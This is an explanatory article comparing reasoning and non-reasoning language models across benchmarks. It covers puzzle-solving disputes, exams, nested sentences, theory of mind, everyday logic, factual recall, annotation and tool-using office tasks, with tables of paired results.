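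Reasoning and non-reasoning models did about equally well on MATH500. Reasoning models did better on AIME 2024, and their lead was larger on AIME 2025. One explanation is that reasoning helps more on harder problems, but people scored higher on the 2025 test than on the 2024 one, so the 2025 test may not be harder. Non-reasoning models might instead have benefited more from older problems that had leaked into their training data.

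The researchers used four puzzles to avoid leaked questions and control the difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and rearranging blocks.

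On the simplest puzzles, the non-reasoning models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models led at medium difficulty. Both kinds scored zero on the hardest puzzles, although the reasoning models' accuracy fell to zero at a higher difficulty. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to use fewer reasoning tokens, despite having plenty left. Giving them the solution algorithm for two of the puzzles did not help.

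The dispute that followed was mainly about the hardest puzzles. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiment's River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution, because the boat holds only three people. Lawsen also argued that models abbreviate long Tower of Hanoi answers even when they know the method. In a small test, several models wrote correct programs for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens. Listing all 32,767 moves would take over 300,000 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move.

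But token limits alone cannot explain the failures. By Lawsen's own calculation, 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 or 13 disks, yet most models failed before nine. Lawsen suggests that they ended their answers before reaching the limit.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing cases with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi cases with more than 12 disks. They replied that models made their first wrong move early, for example at around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. Choosing to keep the answer short would not explain an illegal move. They also noted that models failed at River Crossing with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

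Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They kept each answer short by asking for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. On solvable puzzles, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

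These replications support the objection about River Crossing and part of the original finding on the Tower of Hanoi. The remaining disagreement is partly about what the puzzle measures. Writing a program shows that a model can produce the method, while listing hundreds of moves tests whether it can carry out the method without error.

Neither reply compared reasoning models with non-reasoning ones, so the results at low and medium difficulty stand. These results also help to reconcile the equal-budget experiments. Extra attempts can replace thinking on problems that a model sometimes solves directly, but they help much less when a direct answer almost never works.

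### Answers with no written working

Most of the non-reasoning scores in these experiments come from models that wrote out their steps. A stricter test makes a model answer immediately. Yue and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B to find AIME 2024 problems that a model might get right by guessing. They classed 12 of the 30 problems as guessable because the model answered them correctly in a small share of repeated attempts, for instance under 5%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a few correct guesses are unsurprising.

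Filler tokens are unrelated text placed before the answer. Models released before 2024 could not use them to improve their answers, but many recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5, do substantially better on mathematics problems with them, even when they must answer immediately. Because the filler contains nothing about the problem, the improvement suggests that the models use the extra tokens for computation that never appears in the text. As this ability grows, direct answers can improve without a reasoning stage, which would narrow the gap on problems short enough to solve this way.

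## Paired models compared task by task

Reasoning raises scores a lot on some tasks, barely raises them on others, and occasionally lowers them. Comparing two models on one kind of task shows where the gap comes from, as long as the models are closely related and tested under the same conditions.

### Mathematics, science and technical exams

At launch, o1-preview led GPT-4o by wide margins in mathematics and science, but GPT-4o also had plenty of room for improvement. Epoch AI measured the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o at about 49% on both GPQA Diamond and the hardest level of MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

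Hybrid models show smaller gaps on exam questions. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, tested several with reasoning on and off on two sets of Korean multiple-choice questions. One set has 2,587 questions from 100 technical qualification exams, in fields such as engineering, mining and architecture. The other has 2,822 questions from licensing exams for 14 professions, including medicine, accountancy and law. By default, the prompt told models to work step by step, so the gap measures what a reasoning stage adds to ordinary step-by-step answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

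| Hybrid model | Technical exams, off → on | Gap | Professional exams, off → on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.9 → 79.4 | 2.5 | 74.5 → 77.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 → 68.8 | 3.8 | 58.9 → 61.1 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.5 → 74.5 | 5.0 | 62.1 → 68.2 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.4 → 65.3 | 6.8 | 52.3 → 60.5 | 8.2 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 64.8 → 72.7 | 7.9 | 60.0 → 67.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.3 → 65.7 | 8.5 | 53.0 → 60.2 | 7.2 |

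The gain also depended on the profession. Reasoning helped many models on the accountancy exam, which involves a lot of calculation. It made little difference for most models on the exam for judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents, and larger thinking budgets barely helped. Reasoning probably helped less there because the exam depends on knowing Korean law, and a model cannot work out legal rules it never learned.

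The gap can be larger on harder science questions, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6 on research-level physics. But the same model did slightly worse on terminal tasks with reasoning than without it, so reasoning is not guaranteed to help on technical tasks.

### Which benchmarks showed no gain

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models across its whole collection of benchmarks. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks with such pairs, and they gained more than 5 points on most of the others. These proportions may not hold for everyday use, because benchmarks tend to have short answers that are easy to check, and reasoning models do best on such tasks.

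Reasoning made little difference on GeoBench, where the model estimates a photograph's latitude and longitude, and on a creative writing test by Lech Mazur. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview in personal writing and text editing.

Epoch's explanation is that reasoning training works best where answers are easy to check, as they are in mathematics but not in fiction. Developers have also put a lot of effort into mathematics.

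GeoBench does not fit the first part of this explanation well, because a program can easily measure how far a guess is from the true location. Epoch suggests that the models' ability to interpret images may have held them back, and that developers probably trained less for this task. But reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, which also relies on images.

AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers, is another counterexample. On its leaderboard, o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that has a reputation for good writing and was probably trained with more compute. None of the three is a matched pair with GPT-4.5, so the result is only weak evidence about reasoning itself. Epoch still thinks its explanation is broadly right, but says it is hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a particular benchmark.

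### Nested sentences

Some language tasks require a model to keep track of several relationships at once. In "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over", the truck hit the car, the car bumped the bicycle, and the bicycle fell over. For *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) wrote 360 sentences, each with one to six nested clauses, and 9,720 questions about them. Half the sentences describe plausible events and half use the same grammar to describe unlikely ones, so a model cannot rely on what usually happens.

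The easy questions are about who did what. The medium ones are about how many people or things the sentence mentions, or what happened to a person or thing that the question describes indirectly. The hard ones are about chains of cause and effect. The table shows the two hybrid models' percentage accuracy on the implausible sentences, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Model and nesting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
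|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one clause | 95.4 → 99.2 | 95.0 → 82.5 | 51.2 → 58.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, six clauses | 43.0 → 91.9 | 57.4 → 71.0 | 15.6 → 60.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one clause | 98.3 → 88.3 | 100.0 → 80.0 | 40.9 → 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, six clauses | 32.7 → 69.0 | 34.1 → 56.0 | 6.2 → 23.6 |

Reasoning more than doubled both models' accuracy on easy questions when there were six nested clauses. DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar advantage over DeepSeek-V3, but those are separate models and less closely matched.

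The prompt specified a short answer with no explanation, so the models could not write out any steps in their non-reasoning settings. The gap therefore includes the benefit of writing out any steps at all, and would probably be smaller if the models could show their steps in both settings.

The losses on simple sentences have more than one possible cause. Gemini sometimes misread a sentence as not containing the answer and returned nothing. Some questions are also ambiguous. In a sentence about a lawyer who "prepared his case", the answer key counts only the three people as "entities". The reasoning models counted the case as a fourth, which is a defensible reading. The researchers call this overthinking, but a clearer question might have avoided the error.

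### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what other people believe, want or intend. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models on three multiple-choice benchmarks of this ability. HiToM tests beliefs about other people's beliefs, up to four levels deep, such as where one character thinks another would look for an object. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

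| Non-reasoning → reasoning | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |

Only the two Qwen pairs use the same weights in both the reasoning and non-reasoning settings. Reasoning helped every pair on ToMBench and none on ToMATO. Results on HiToM were mixed.

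Gong and colleagues argue that long reasoning can harm performance on social reasoning tasks, because a model has few intermediate results to check and may abandon a correct initial answer. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest.

But the researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust it, which may explain part of the loss. R1's wrong answers on HiToM clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens at a typical four characters per token, so the limit may have cut off many responses before the model gave an answer. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking early and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. Shorter thinking may work better, or the model may have had room to finish.

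Question format also mattered. Without the list of possible answers, Qwen3-8B scored 62.9% on HiToM with reasoning and 51.0% without it, reversing the original result. Gong and colleagues found that reasoning models often searched for reasons to pick one of the options instead of working through the story.

The HiToM results also fit poorly with the idea that reasoning helps wherever answers are easy to check. A program can mark the answers because they come directly from the story, yet most of the reasoning models did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts when the answer options were given.

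### Everyday logic

People's conclusions sometimes differ from those that formal logic allows. Most people would conclude from "You may have cake or fruit" that they may have cake, but standard formal logic does not support that step. Formal logic does allow the step from "You are obliged to tell the truth" to "You are obliged to tell the truth or lie", but that step sounds wrong to most people.

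For *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), Ozeki, Ando and colleagues wrote 200 questions covering ten patterns of inference. Everyday judgement and formal logic agree on four of the patterns and disagree on six. The study includes two pairs in which, according to the researchers, the reasoning and non-reasoning models share a base model. These are Olmo 3.1 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Qwen3-30B. The description of the experiment gives the Qwen reasoning model 80 billion parameters, but the results list it as 30 billion. The non-reasoning models wrote out their steps.

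Both members of each pair scored 95% to 100% where the two standards agree. The table covers the 120 questions on which they disagree.

| Model | Everyday answers, no extra instruction | Everyday answers when asked for them | Formal answers when asked for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1, non-reasoning | 46.1% | 64.2% | 91.9% |
| Olmo 3.1, reasoning | 30.6% | 74.7% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, non-reasoning | 59.2% | 80.3% | 97.5% |
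| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 27.5% | 75.6% | 99.4% |

Ozeki and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are biased towards formal logic and that instructions give only limited control over this. The first column supports the claim about bias. But a single instruction removed most of the difference between the Qwen models and put the Olmo reasoning model ahead of its counterpart. The reasoning models seem mainly to have read an ambiguous question more formally, and a user can often fix that by saying which standard to apply. The researchers based their everyday labels on the literature in logic and linguistics and have not yet tested them against the judgements of large numbers of people.

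### Factual recall and guessing

A test of factual knowledge can measure a model's accuracy and its hallucination rate. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers incorrectly instead of declining to answer. Suppose two models each answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first answers 45 of the other 60 incorrectly and the second only 15, both have an accuracy of 40%, but their hallucination rates are 75% and 25%.

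In its 2025 year-end report, Artificial Analysis compared open-weight models on its factual test, AA-Omniscience. Larger models were reliably more accurate. The hallucination rate was less closely related to size, which the firm attributes to other training decisions.

Turning on reasoning adds no parameters, so it probably cannot help much with facts the model never stored. It could still help the model recall a fact it does not produce immediately or rule out a wrong answer, and it could make the model more or less willing to guess. The Korean law results are consistent with a limited effect on accuracy, but they cannot show an effect on guessing, because a guess on a multiple-choice exam can earn points even when the model is unsure.

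### Expert annotation

Annotation means labelling text according to written guidelines, for example deciding whether a central bank statement points to higher or lower interest rates. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 items that experts in finance, law and biomedicine had already labelled. It compared two reasoning models (o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking) against four older non-reasoning models, but no two of the six form a matched pair.

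For each of the five datasets, the researchers compared each reasoning model with the best non-reasoning result from direct answers and the best from step-by-step prompting. Only 2 of the 20 comparisons were statistically significant. Both involved Claude, which led the best step-by-step results by 6 points on relations between companies and people in financial documents and by 7 points on biomedical abstracts. With 20 tests at the 5% level, about one significant result would be expected by chance.

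This does not show that the two kinds of model are equally good. Each dataset had only 200 items, so a 5-point lead came from just 10 items. Choosing the best of four non-reasoning models separately for each dataset also made the comparison harder for the reasoning models. Averaged over all five datasets, Claude scored 72.9% and o3-mini 72.0%, while the best single non-reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 68.7%.

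Step-by-step prompting lowered the average scores of all four non-reasoning models by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Writing out extra steps may help little when the difficulty is interpreting a specialised guideline.

### Office tasks with tools

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* covers work from 44 occupations, such as preparing documents, slides and spreadsheets. Models can browse the web and run commands on a computer. Blind comparisons between pairs of results determine each model's Elo score. On the standard Elo scale, a lead of *d* points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

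The scores below come from a copy archived on June 3, 2026. Most have a margin of error of about ±25 points, and those for the strongest models are somewhat less certain.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Difference | Expected win rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1769 | 1315 | +454 | 93% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1481 | 1326 | +155 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1753 | 1677 | +76 | 61% |
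| Qwen3.6 35B | 1299 | 1225 | +74 | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1048 | 1047 | +1 | 50% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 906 | 1047 | −141 | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 614 | 1080 | −466 | 6% |

GPT-5.5 scored 1315 without reasoning, 1443 at low effort, 1650 at medium, 1755 at high and 1769 at extra-high, so most of the gain came before the highest setting. The gap between no reasoning and the highest listed effort has also grown over successive OpenAI models, from 227 points for GPT-5.1 to 245 for GPT-5.2, 332 for GPT-5.4 and 454 for GPT-5.5.

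The gaps for Anthropic's models are much smaller, which may partly reflect how the settings work. Claude Opus 4.7 ran at high effort even without reasoning, and the effort setting on Claude models affects the whole response. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1599 at high effort, 143 points more than its 1456 at low effort. Turning on reasoning and raising effort to the maximum added only another 77 points. A Claude model without a reasoning stage may still do a lot of work in its answers and tool calls, whereas GPT-5.5 may do less when its reasoning is off.

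Tools may also reduce the need for separate reasoning, as they seem to on terminal tasks. Artificial Analysis observed in its year-end report that using more tokens did not improve results on these tasks, and that effective tool use mattered more.

Ease of checking alone also doesn't easily explain the GPT-5.5 result. Slide decks and legal memos have no single correct answer, yet reasoning helps more on them than in most of the other comparisons. Developers may have become better at training models on such work. Epoch noted in 2025 that OpenAI was developing methods for tasks that are hard to check.

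Some of the negative results seem to come from problems with particular models. DeepSeek V3.1 did far worse with reasoning in August 2025, but its September update, V3.1 Terminus, scored 1004 with reasoning and 975 without. The quick reversal suggests a fault in how the earlier model used tools or formatted its output when reasoning.

Reasoning lowered the scores of the early-2026 Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters by 130 to 158 points, but made little difference to those with 27, 122 and 397 billion. The 35-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so it may behave more like a small model. Its successor, Qwen3.6 35B, released two months later, gained 74 points from reasoning, so the drop probably doesn't reflect a fixed limit for models of that size.
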